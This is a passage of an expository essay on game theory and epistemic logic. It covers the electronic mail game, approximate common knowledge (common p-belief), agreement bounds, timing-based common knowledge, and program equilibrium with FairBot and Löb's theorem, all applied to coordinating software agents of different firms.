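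Morris and Shin's conditions for this collapse are that M is above 1 and ε is smaller than δ. The condition on M puts the cooperation threshold, M/(M + 1), above one half, while an agent's credence that its last message arrived is always just below one half. The stakes can be quite ordinary. In *Rubinstein's Proof*, Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) work through the argument with a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, and an agent with an unconfirmed message expects to lose more than 1 by acting. The condition on ε ensures that an agent that has heard nothing takes the silence as bad news about the supplier rather than as a lost message.

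More reliable messages don't help. If A gets no reply, either its own message or the reply was lost, and reducing ε, the chance that a message is lost, makes both less likely in almost the same proportion. A's credence that its own message failed therefore only moves closer to one half. Before sending the message, A is 99.999 per cent sure it will arrive. But the exchange ends only when a message fails, so one agent is always left without a reply to its last message.

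A more reliable network can even make cooperation harder. Suppose the system has one chance in a million of not being ready and the loss is 5. If the network loses one message in 100,000 and B hears nothing, B is about 91 per cent sure that the system is ready and A's message was lost. B can then reasonably switch, and A, knowing this, can switch too. If the network instead loses one message in ten million and B hears nothing, B is about 91 per cent sure that the system is not ready. B therefore doesn't switch, and it follows step by step that neither agent switches in any other state.

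### Why the plan no longer works

In the electronic mail game, unlike in the successful plan, the agents choose only after seeing their messages, and each cares only about its own firm's loss. Morris and Shin show that cooperation collapses only when both conditions hold.

If the owners could bind their agents in advance, the plan would work even though the firms have different interests. The plan requires A to switch even when no confirmation has arrived, which is roughly an even bet between losing 1,000 and gaining 1. But A faces this bet on only about 2 in every 100,000 nights when the system is ready, so agreeing to it beforehand is worthwhile. An agent that decides afresh each night will refuse the bet. Its partner can predict that refusal and has to allow for it, so the plan fails even on nights when the messages did arrive.

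Sharing the losses also solves the problem. Suppose both firms lose M when one agent switches alone. Staying is then no longer safe for A, because B might be switching, and A's threshold falls to M/(2M + 1). With a loss of 1,000, that is 0.49975. If A gets no confirmation, its credence that its message arrived is 0.4999975, which is just enough, so it switches. This works whenever ε is at most 1/(M + 1). The two firms could agree to these payoffs in a contract.

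Coordination can also fail when every message arrives. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, each message arrives either immediately or after a short delay, with equal probability, and the agents' clocks are not synchronised. Suppose the delay is one second, and an agent gains 1 for every second in which both have switched and loses M for every second in which it has switched alone. If A expects B to switch ten seconds after receiving the message, A does best to wait eleven seconds after sending it, to allow for the delay. If B expects A to wait eleven seconds after sending, B does best to wait eleven seconds after receiving. A should then wait twelve, and so on, so no pair of finite waiting times is stable and neither agent ever switches. If both agents instead obeyed an instruction to switch as soon as they knew, they would switch at most one second apart.

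### When an adversary chooses which messages fail

A plan that relies on ε being small needs a reliable estimate of ε, but Halpern points out that this probability is often hard to characterise in the situations the generals represent. Computer scientists therefore like guarantees that hold even if an adversary decides which messages get through. The successful plan is useless against an adversary, who can make A switch alone every time by blocking A's one message.

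George Varghese and Nancy Lynch showed in 1996 that random choices can make agents less likely to disagree, but that this probability falls only slowly as the agents exchange more rounds of messages. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) sets out the conditions. The agents exchange messages for R rounds, and each begins with a 1 (ready) or a 0 (not ready). No agent may act if any begins with 0, and all must act if all begin with 1 and every message arrives. An adversary chooses the starting values and which messages are lost, without seeing the agents' random choices. Here, Varghese and Lynch's algorithm limits the probability that the agents disagree to 1/R.

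In this algorithm, one agent picks a whole number k at random from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Every agent keeps track of its level, which starts at 0 and becomes one more than the lowest level it has heard of among the others. At level 1 an agent knows everyone's starting values, at level 2 it knows that everyone knows them, and so on. At the end, an agent acts if it knows k, knows that everyone began with 1, and has reached level k. Final levels never differ by more than one, so the agents can disagree only if k equals the higher level. The adversary can control the levels but can't see k, so the probability that it makes them disagree is at most 1/R.

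No algorithm can do better. An agent that has heard nothing must not act, because another agent may have begun with 0, while an agent that has received every message must act. A chain of cases connects these extremes, and each pair of neighbouring cases looks identical to one of the agents. The probability of acting must rise from 0 to 1 along this chain in R steps, and no step can be larger than the permitted probability of disagreement, so that probability must be at least 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved this limit, which the algorithm achieves. Varghese and Lynch's own proof had given a lower limit of 1/(R + 1).

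The agents therefore need 100,000 rounds to bring the probability of disagreement down to 0.00001, which takes about 17 minutes at 100 rounds a second. Even then, the guarantee is only that they will almost certainly do the same thing, which may be not acting at all. If the adversary cuts the connection halfway through, they act together only about half the time.

Random message losses are much easier to deal with. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) studies a related task in which two agents may begin with different values and should end with the same one. If the network loses each message independently with probability q, and q is at most one half, the paper's method reduces the expected disagreement to at most q^r in r rounds. When one message in ten is lost, five rounds are enough to reach 0.00001, compared with 100,000 rounds when the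 losses are not random. Both results assume that the agents follow the algorithm they are given, so neither covers an agent that reconsiders at the end whether acting is in its interest.

### Lederman's objection

The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks something must be wrong with models in which thousands of confirmations are not enough. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017), he imagines two generals who exchange seventeen messages, stay on their hilltops, and then have to explain themselves to the Queen. A sensible general who had received his fourth message could accept that there was no common knowledge and still conclude that he should attack, because anyone would attack after three messages, including the other general. Lederman also cites several experiments with similar games in which many people act after a few messages.

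Lederman attributes the failure to an assumption that the models need at every step. In the electronic mail game, step 2 works only if B is sure that A is rational, meaning that A maximises its expected payoff. Step 3 requires A to be sure that B is rational and that B is sure of A's rationality. Each further message requires another layer of this certainty, so the refusal spreads through every state only if the agents' rationality is common knowledge. Lederman proves that the failure does not follow from any finite number of layers.

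In one of his examples, the gain is 1, the loss is 2 and the network loses one message in ten. B has received one message and answered it. B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A is a bold type, which switches after sending one message even though that is a losing bet. Otherwise A is a cautious type, which switches only after sending two. If A is bold, B gains 1 by switching. If A is cautious, B loses 11/19 on average, because its answer may not have arrived. B's expected gain from switching is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 × 11/19, or about 0.37, so a rational B switches. A rational A that expects this can also switch once it has sent two messages. In longer versions of the example, both agents are rational and certain of each other's rationality, and the only doubt is many layers down in their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

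If we drop the assumption that rationality is common knowledge, the agents can act together but won't necessarily do so. Lederman concludes that the assumption is a simplification that makes models easier to solve, much as physicists treat a moving object as a single point.

Defenders can answer that a slight suspicion that one's partner is irrational doesn't rescue cooperation when a lot is at stake. In the example, the loss was only twice the gain. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the same calculation shows that B needs to be about 99.8 per cent sure that A is the bold type. Unless some agent is that confident, or might be at some layer of beliefs about beliefs, the refusal spreads as before.

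The assumption of common belief in rationality may also suit some artificial agents better than it suits people. Lederman accepts that generals with this common belief would fail to attack, but replies that real people don't have it. Two copies of a published program that maximises its owner's expected payoff might come much closer to having it. But an agent whose owner has set it to switch on the first message counts as "bold" in this model, and a partner that is sure of this can safely switch too.

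Game theorists have found the same failure outside Rubinstein's setting. Morris's *Faulty Communication* shows that it survives more realistic timing and more than two players, and may survive when players choose whether to send messages. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme got the same result without any messages, using two players who each see a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz generalised it in 2007. Their theorem, as summarised in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* (Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin, 2020), is that whenever a player's beliefs allow several rational actions, some very similar beliefs allow only one.

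These results make the electronic mail game hard to dismiss as a curiosity, but some unreliable channels still allow coordination. Lederman notes that a fixed limit on the number of messages creates new equilibria in which the players act after enough of them. A single message with no confirmation also works. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs each player separately, and the players can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough for the stakes. If the mediator's messages each fail one time in 100,000, an agent that receives one is 99.999 per cent sure that its partner has too.

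## How close to common knowledge is close enough?

Two agents can act together after one unconfirmed message but may be unable to after 50,000 confirmations. The number of layers of knowledge can't explain this, because the confirmations produce far more layers. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives a better measure, which replaces knowledge with belief of at least some fixed probability, the same at every layer.

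### Common p-belief

An agent p-believes a claim if its credence in the claim is at least p. Whether it does so depends on the state, since the state includes what the agent has learned. Write Πᵢ(ω) for the set of states that agent i cannot rule out when the true state is ω. The p-belief operator turns an event E into another event,

Bᵢᵖ(E) = {ω : P(E | Πᵢ(ω)) ≥ p},

which is the set of states in which agent i p-believes E. Because the result is itself an event, the other agent can have beliefs about it in turn.

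E is common p-belief if everyone p-believes E, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E, and so on. Checking this directly would take infinitely many steps, so Monderer and Samet used a definition that needs only two. Call an event p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it occurs. E is then common p-belief if some p-evident event F has occurred and everyone p-believes E whenever F occurs. Kajii and Morris (2019), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, call such events "almost public". For example, "everyone heard the fire alarm" is almost public if anyone who hears the alarm is nearly sure that everybody else does.

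To see that the two definitions agree, suppose that everyone p-believes E whenever a p-evident event F occurs. When F occurs, each agent gives F a probability of at least p, and so gives at least p to anything that is always true when F occurs. That includes the fact that everyone p-believes E, so everyone p-believes this fact too. This second layer of belief also holds whenever F occurs, so the same step produces the third layer and all the others.

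For the other direction, suppose that every layer holds, and let C be the event that they all do. Each layer implies the one before it, because an agent is never wrong about its own beliefs. For example, if A p-believes "we both p-believe E", then A does p-believe E. The layers are therefore a shrinking series of events, and each agent assigns every one of them a probability of at least p. These probabilities converge to the probability of C, so each agent also assigns C at least p, which makes C the p-evident event that the second definition requires. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) extends the proof to agents whose signals can take a continuous range of values.

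### From shared belief to joint action

Monderer and Samet's theorem is about strict equilibria, in which each agent would do worse by changing its action alone. If a combination of actions is a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, it is still a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief, for some p below 1.

The proof is easiest with p-dominance. A combination of actions is p-dominant if each agent's action is a best response whenever that agent assigns a probability of at least p to the others playing their parts. In the assurance game, switching together is p-dominant for p = M/(M + 1), which is the cooperation threshold. With finitely many actions, every strict equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below 1, because an action that is strictly best when the others are certain to play their parts is still best when they are extremely likely to.

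*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) gives a short version of the rest. Let p be the threshold, and let C be the event that the payoffs of the assurance game are common p-belief.

1. Change the rules so that an agent must switch whenever it p-believes C, and may choose freely otherwise. This modified game has an equilibrium, by the usual theorem that equilibria exist.
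2. Now remove the compulsion. An agent that was choosing freely is already doing the best it can.
3. An agent that had to switch gives C a probability of at least p. Whenever C occurs, the other agent p-believes C too and therefore switches. So the first agent gives at least p to its partner's switching, and by p-dominance it wants to switch anyway.

Nobody gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium of the original game. (An agent that switches here is sure of its own payoffs, and doubts only what the other will do.)

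The theorem shows only that agents *can* act together. If each expects the other to stay put, both stay put, even with full common knowledge. But in games like this one, common p-belief is necessary as well as sufficient. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) considers two agents that each know when acting is ruled out for them. Once they have eliminated every strategy that could not be worthwhile, an agent acts only if it p-believes that there is common p-belief that acting is possible for both, where p is the threshold. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the agents therefore need at least 99 per cent confidence at every layer, so a thousand layers at 100 per cent followed by one at 50 per cent are not enough.

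### One message or fifty thousand

Suppose A sends B a single message when the supplier's system is ready, and B does not reply. The network loses the message with probability ε. Let F be the event that B receives the message. When F occurs, B is certain of it and A assigns it probability 1 − ε, so F is (1 − ε)-evident. Both agents are also certain that the system is ready, so its readiness is common (1 − ε)-belief. If the network loses one message in 100,000, this is common 99.999 per cent belief.

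Switching together is then an equilibrium if 1 − ε is at least M/(M + 1), that is, if M is at most (1 − ε)/ε, or 99,999. Below that figure, A strictly prefers to switch when it has sent the message, and B when it has received one. A switches alone on one ready night in 100,000. This is the plan that worked earlier for two agents with a single owner, but here each agent follows it in its own interest. It works because B never confirms, so A learns nothing from silence and its credence stays at 99.999 per cent.

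Morris and Shin show that with endless confirmations, the system's readiness is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more. To prove this, suppose there were a p-evident event F throughout which each agent p-believes that the system is ready. F can't include the state in which A has sent nothing, because A then knows that the system isn't ready. Among the states in F, take the one with the fewest messages. One of the agents can't tell this state from the state with one message fewer, and thinks the state with fewer messages is more likely. But that state is outside F, so this agent gives F a probability of less than one half, and F is not p-evident.

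More information can therefore destroy common p-belief. Suppose the supplier's system is ready on 99,999 nights in 100,000 and neither agent can find out anything about a particular night. Its readiness is then common 99.999 per cent belief every night. If A can see whether the system is ready, and the computers exchange confirmations over a network that loses only one message in ten million, readiness is never common belief even at 50 per cent. B could ignore the confirmations, but this helps only if A can count on B to do so. It is simpler for the owners to turn the confirmations off.

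Small measurement errors have the same effect even when the agents send no messages. In an example that Kajii and Morris discuss, two agents each read a position on a circular dial, and their readings differ by up to ε. Suppose they should not act if either reading is in a forbidden zone. If the readings are always identical, "we are both outside the zone" is common p-belief whenever it is true. If the readings can differ at all, and ε is small compared with the zone, that statement is never common p-belief for any p above one half.

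An agent whose reading is just outside the zone assigns a probability of about one half to its partner's reading being inside. To p-believe that its partner's reading is also outside, the agent needs a reading at least ε(2p − 1) beyond the edge. At the next layer, it must p-believe that its partner's reading is at least that far out, so its own reading must be another ε(2p − 1) further out. With p = 0.99 and ε equal to 1/100,000 of the dial, about 51,000 layers are enough to cover the whole dial.

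### Sure of every link, but not of all together

Iterated p-belief is closely related to common p-belief but much weaker. Morris calls E *iterated* p-belief if A p-believes E, A p-believes that B p-believes E, A p-believes that B p-believes that A p-believes E, and so on, and the same holds for the chains that begin with B. The two conditions are equivalent when p = 1. For any lower p, E can be iterated p-belief without being common p-belief, as Morris shows with an example that uses an ordinary die.

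A learns whether the die shows "1 or 2", "3", "4" or "5 or 6". B learns only whether the result is among 1, 3 and 4 or among 2, 5 and 6. Let E be the event that the result is 3 or less, let p be 0.6, and suppose the die shows 3. A knows the result. B knows only that it is 1, 3 or 4, and its beliefs are as follows.

| Claim | Results that make it true, among 1, 3 and 4 | B's credence |
|---|---|---|
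| The result is 3 or less | 1, 3 | 2/3 |
| A p-believes that the result is 3 or less | 1, 3 | 2/3 |
| A p-believes that B p-believes it | 3, 4 | 2/3 |
| All three | 3 | 1/3 |

The third claim is false if the result is 1. A would have learned "1 or 2", and B would p-believe E after a 1 but not after a 2, so A would be only half sure that B p-believes E. B also assigns probability 2/3 to every longer chain, so E is iterated p-belief. But common p-belief requires B to be confident that the claims are all true at once, and B assigns that a probability of only 1/3, which is the same problem as with the 100,000 lottery tickets.

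For any p below 1 and any r above one half, Morris constructs a case in which E is almost always iterated p-belief but never common r-belief. Two agents could thus be 99.999 per cent sure at every link of every chain and still not have common belief at 51 per cent. This can prevent action even when the stakes are modest. In one of Morris's games, each agent gains 9 from success and loses 10 by acting alone, so the threshold is only 10/19, or about 53 per cent, yet neither agent ever acts.

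It is hard to say how often this would matter in practice. For p = 0.999 and r = 0.501, Morris's construction needs about 5 × 10^13,213 states, though the only proven minimum is nine. He calls both figures very loose. When there are few states, long chains of belief are good evidence of common belief. Morris proves that with n states, iterated p-belief implies common belief at the level 1 − 2ⁿ(1 − p). At 99.999 per cent confidence and ten states, that level is 98.98 per cent. With 17 or more states, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

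Owners who want their agents to act together should therefore be wary of testing expectations one level at a time, for instance by checking what A expects of B and then what B thinks A expects. An event that both agents can observe almost perfectly is better evidence because it supports every level at once.

Morris shows that iterated p-belief determines whether joint action lasts among agents that repeatedly adjust their strategies to what their partners did before. He doesn't find this learning process especially convincing, but the result suggests that agents that learn by trial and error may need a different kind of approximate common knowledge from agents that reason their way to an equilibrium.

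### When a high probability is enough by itself

In the electronic mail game, an event can be 99.999 per cent likely beforehand and have no chance of being common belief at 50 per cent. For any level below 50 per cent, a high enough probability beforehand rules this out if the agents share a prior, meaning that they started from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. Kajii and Morris proved that an event with probability 1 − δ is then common p-belief between two agents with a probability of at least

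1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), for p below one half.

(The event has to consist of one condition that A can check and one that B can check, though either condition may be trivial.) With δ = 0.00001, the bound gives these figures:

| p | Multiplier of δ | Guaranteed probability of common p-belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.99997 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | 0.99975 |
| 0.499 | 250.5 | 0.9975 |
| 0.4999 | 2,500.5 | 0.975 |
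| 0.49999 | 25,000.5 | 0.75 |

The guarantee stops holding at about p = 0.4999975. A smaller δ would move that point closer to one half, but at one half the denominator is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The bound helps with actions that are worth taking at slightly less than an even chance. If both firms lose M whenever one agent switches alone, the threshold is M/(2M + 1), which is always below one half, and the multiplier becomes M + 1. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and the supplier's system is ready with probability 0.99999. Then, in some equilibrium, the agents switch together with probability at least 0.98999, however badly the channel between them is designed. If each firm bears only its own loss, the threshold is above one half whenever the loss exceeds the gain, and the bound does not help.

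The result also weakens quickly as the group grows. Oyama (2018), in *Review on Common Beliefs*, states a general version in which the agents' belief thresholds must add up to less than 1. If ten agents share the same threshold, it must be below 10 per cent, so the result covers an action only if it is worth taking even when the other nine will probably not all join in. For agents in a network, *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) defines a counterpart of common p-belief and derives a similar fixed-point property.

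Agents from different developers may not share a prior, in which case the bound doesn't apply. Monderer and Samet's theorem doesn't require a shared prior, but it applies only if the agents already have common p-belief.

Some doubts are harmless even when p is high. Kajii and Morris point out that if the agents' characteristics are independent and almost certainly normal, common p-belief follows for p close to 1. Suppose A and B are each reliable with independent probability 0.99999, and each knows whether it is itself reliable. Because A's reliability is no evidence about B's, a reliable A assigns probability 0.99999 to B being reliable, and vice versa. "We are both reliable" is therefore 0.99999-evident, so it is common 99.999 per cent belief whenever it is true. The agents can act on it if the possible loss is no more than 99,999 times the gain.

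The confirmations and the dial caused trouble because each agent's own information changed its view of what the other had learned. At the limit of its knowledge, each agent always thought the other was about as likely as not to know less. An independent doubt about a partner's character doesn't grow this way from one layer of beliefs to the next.

### Too many places to meet

So far the agents have chosen between two actions. Monderer and Samet's theorem covers any finite number of actions, but its conclusion can fail when the agents choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin show this with two friends who meet every weekend on a long street, with an open-air bar at position 0 and an indoor restaurant at position 1. Dry and wet weather are equally likely, and the friends would like to meet at the bar when it is dry and at the restaurant when it is wet. One friend lives in the town and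 sees the weather. The other is visiting and has a forecast that is wrong with probability ε, so the weather is common (1 − ε)-belief.

In dry weather, if the resident goes to position x and the visitor to y, their payoffs are

resident: −(x − y)² − y; visitor: −(x − y)² − x.

In wet weather, the last term is added instead of subtracted. Since that term depends only on where the *other* person goes, each of them can affect their own payoff only by being close to the other. The best position is therefore the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by probability. Write x_d and x_w for the resident's positions in dry and wet weather, and y_d and y_w for the visitor's positions after a dry and a wet forecast. In equilibrium,

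x_d = (1 − ε)y_d + εy_w and x_w = εy_d + (1 − ε)y_w.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

x_w − x_d = (1 − 2ε)(y_w − y_d).

The visitor's equations have the same form, so y_w − y_d = (1 − 2ε)(x_w − x_d). Combining this with the resident's equations shows that the resident's gap equals (1 − 2ε)² times itself, so it must be zero unless the forecast is always right or always wrong. The friends then have to meet at the same place whatever the weather, and each earns 0 on average, whereas with a perfect forecast they could earn 0.5.

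Morris and Shin report that Shin and Williamson proved in 1996 that this holds generally. A convention that lets people choose from a continuum can depend only on events that are common knowledge whenever they occur. At first sight, an agent that is 99.999 per cent sure cannot rely on such a convention, because no credence below 1 is enough.

But the result depends on agents that pursue extremely small gains. Suppose the friends do go to the bar when they expect dry weather and to the restaurant when they expect wet weather, and the forecast is wrong once in 100,000 times. The resident's best reply in dry weather is to stand one 100,000th of the way along the street from the bar, which improves the resident's payoff by ε², or one ten-billionth. The visitor then has a reason to move a little too, and the convention gradually breaks down. However, it would take about 35,000 such adjustments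 to halve the distance between their two meeting places.

A coarser set of choices prevents even the first adjustment. On a street one kilometre long, allowing only positions more than two centimetres apart is enough, because the bar is then the permitted position closest to the resident's ideal one. Agents that have to settle on a price or a quantity could likewise agree to use round numbers.

### How far near-certain agents can disagree

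In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two agents share a prior, and their current credences in some event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. This holds even if the agents have seen different evidence.

Monderer and Samet showed that common p-belief is nearly as good as common knowledge, because the two agents' credences can then differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman halved this limit to 1 − p in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996). When p is 99.999 per cent, the credences can therefore differ by at most 0.00001.

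Neeman's proof starts from a p-evident event that underlies the common p-belief. A's region is the set of states in which A p-believes this event, and B's region is defined in the same way. A has the same credence in the disputed event X throughout A's region, so that credence equals the average probability of X over the region. At least a share p of A's region overlaps with B's. If m is the probability of X within the overlap, A's credence must lie between pm and pm + (1 − p). B's credence lies between the same limits, so the two credences differ by at most 1 − p.

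An example with three states shows that the limit cannot be lower. State 2 has nearly all the probability, and states 1 and 3 each have a probability of about 0.00001. A can't tell state 1 from state 2, and B can't tell state 2 from state 3. Let X be the event that the state is 1 or 2. In state 2, A is certain of X and B is 99.999 per cent sure of it, and it is common 99.999 per cent belief that they hold these credences.

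Agents need less common knowledge to agree than to act together. Morris shows that a limit of 2(1 − p) on their disagreement still holds if they would have common p-belief only after ignoring some of their information. In the electronic mail game, once B has received a message, both agents are certain that the system is ready, but they still don't switch even though they agree.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure closeness to common knowledge with two numbers: how far an event is from being one that each agent can recognise exactly, and how often the claim in question is false when that event occurs. They use both numbers to bound how much agents can disagree, in their estimates of quantities as well as in their probabilities. Their results also cover agents that repeatedly exchange estimates over a noisy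 channel. All these bounds assume a shared prior, so two agents that started with different probabilities can fully know each other's credences and still disagree widely.

### Delivery that is certain but not prompt

Common knowledge can also fail because of timing alone. When a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so it has to become common knowledge for everyone at the same instant. If a message may take either one or two seconds to arrive and the agents' clocks may differ, there is no such instant. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, observe that by this standard nothing new that people say in a video meeting becomes common knowledge, because internet delays vary. Yet it would be hard to explain why the participants should not behave as if what they said were common knowledge.

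Gonczarowski and Moses therefore tie each agent's knowledge to an event the agent can observe instead of to a moment in time. A message's content is common knowledge in their sense if A, when sending it, knows that B, when receiving it, will know that A, when sending it, knew the content, and so on. This requires sending and receiving to "co-occur", which means that in every possible history either both happen at some time or neither ever does. A letter sent by carrier pigeon meets this requirement even if the flight takes seven or eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive.

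They apply the definition to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one general learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. If the generals waited for common knowledge in the traditional sense, they would still be waiting at sundown. But it is an equilibrium for the first general to prepare when the emissary leaves and for the second to prepare when the emissary arrives.

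The generals succeed partly because both can recognise sundown. Certain delivery was not enough for the two agents that lost money for every second in which only one had switched. The supplier's readiness was common knowledge between them in Gonczarowski and Moses's sense, but their clocks were unsynchronised, so they had no shared moment at which to act.

If the network can lose the message, the two events no longer co-occur, and the new definition fails just as the old one does. But Gonczarowski and Moses note that common p-belief can replace common knowledge here too for agents whose losses are finite. Suppose A sends B one message in the afternoon about a switch at midnight, and B doesn't reply. The message may take an hour or two, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that it never arrives. Switching together is still an equilibrium if the loss from switching alone is less than 99,999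 times the gain from switching together.

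## What do agents that can read each other's code need to know?

An agent could settle some of its doubts about a partner by reading the partner's program. Game theorists study this possibility with program games. In the program game based on the prisoner's dilemma, each of the two owners submits a program instead of choosing directly whether to cooperate or defect. Each program receives the other's source code (the text its programmer wrote), and the programs' outputs decide the payoffs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner gains by submitting a different one. The rules guarantee that the program shown is the program that runs, and every result below depends on that guarantee.

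### Cooperating only with a copy

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Two copies earn 2 each. If B's owner submits anything else, A's CliqueBot defects and B earns at most 1.

To compare its text with another program's, the program needs a copy of its own text. It can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Programmers get around this with a "quine", which stores part of its text as data and uses the data twice, once as it stands and once inside quotation marks. *Program equilibrium* recounts that J. V. Howard had a working example in 1988, written in BASIC, which printed "Same Program" when given a copy of itself.

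Suppose the shops' programmer types two spaces where the wholesaler's typed one. The texts then differ, so both programs defect and each firm earns 1. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Oesterheld gives another example. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other.

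The agents also have to agree on what the shared text should do. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, proved that copy-checking programs can support any payoffs the players can reach, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it. For example, the agreed text could make B always cooperate and A cooperate only 60 per cent of the time. A then earns 2.4 on average and B earns 1.2, which B's owner still prefers to the 1 from mutual defection. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out.

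### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program would respond to what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is written. The obvious way to do this is to run the opponent's program and copy the result. But if both owners submit such a program, A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and neither ever finishes.

FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev devised, instead searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about programs. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

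Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to face the same regress, with each waiting for the other to commit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict this outcome, and that all of them, himself included, were wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem: if a system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then it proves X. □X means "X is provable". Let a be the claim that A's FairBot cooperates with B's FairBot, and b the claim that B's FairBot cooperates with A's.

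1. By the definition of FairBot, □b → a and □a → b. The system can prove both by inspecting the code.
2. A proof of "a and b" yields a proof of each part, so □(a and b) → (□a and □b).
3. Together, these steps give □(a and b) → (a and b).
4. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "a and b" as X. The system therefore proves "a and b".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

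Neither program ever runs the other. Each looks through finite texts, and one of those texts is the proof.

The theorem may still seem to produce a conclusion from nothing. Its proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Logicians construct such sentences with much the same trick that programmers use to write a quine.

1. Suppose the system proves □X → X.
2. If L had a proof, the system could also prove □L, by checking that proof. L and □L together imply X, so X would have a proof too. Hence □L → □X.
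3. From steps 1 and 2, □L → X.
4. But L is equivalent to that very statement, so the system has now proved L.
5. It can therefore prove □L, and by step 3 it proves X.

The argument works equally well for defection. A program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects looks more generous than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other. Oesterheld explains in the interview that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, and that the programs do whatever they try to prove first.

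Another variant doesn't need Löb's theorem when it meets a copy of itself. It searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Against a copy, the proof is trivial because both parts of that claim are about the output of the same program. If the copy's code contains an extra space, the proof is only slightly longer.

### Never the sucker

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only after proving in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate, so it is unexploitable if Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

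Being unexploitable guarantees only that a program avoids the sucker's payoff. A program that always defects is unexploitable too, but it earns only 1 against FairBot, where another FairBot would earn 2. FairBot itself earns 2 against a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could earn 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, and they designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a constant defector. Oesterheld is less sure that the fault needs correcting. An unconditional cooperator could be bait, since its owner might have chosen at random between it and a second program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the first. The second program would defect against any agent that exploits the first.

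### Which axioms?

PrudentBot's two proofs need different axioms. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the false one that a constant defector cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with the defector. Proving that FairBot defects against the defector therefore requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So PrudentBot makes its second check in PA+1, a stronger system that adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it used Peano arithmetic for both checks, it could no longer cooperate with its own copies.

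A well-meant upgrade can therefore prevent cooperation. Suppose A's owner submits PrudentBot, and B's owner submits a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 because the extra axioms let it prove more. PrudentBot can't show that this FairBot defects against a constant defector without proving that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, and each firm earns 1. A's owner could have avoided this by using a still stronger system for the second check, which Barasz and colleagues note lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, concludes that owners have to coordinate on proof systems, because it is hard for other programs to prove things about one that uses too strong a system.

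Two plain FairBots need less in common. They can cooperate while using different systems if both systems include a common core in which Löb's theorem works, and the core can prove that they include it. The systems may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent. But the second FairBot is not safe. It would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1, because its false axiom implies that such a proof exists. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, that program always defects.

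### Programs that must stop searching

FairBot as defined so far isn't a real program, since no program can search through infinitely many proofs and report that it found none. Critch's version stops after trying all proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small, it defects even against a willing partner. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) write in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that ten characters are too few to prove even that a constant defector defects. They say a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be enough in any reasonable proof language.

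Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and it follows that two bounded FairBots cooperate if their limits are both large enough. The limits don't have to be equal, and the programs can be in different programming languages. The result has several requirements:

- The proof system must be able to describe any computable function, write a number k in roughly log k symbols, and allow abbreviations.
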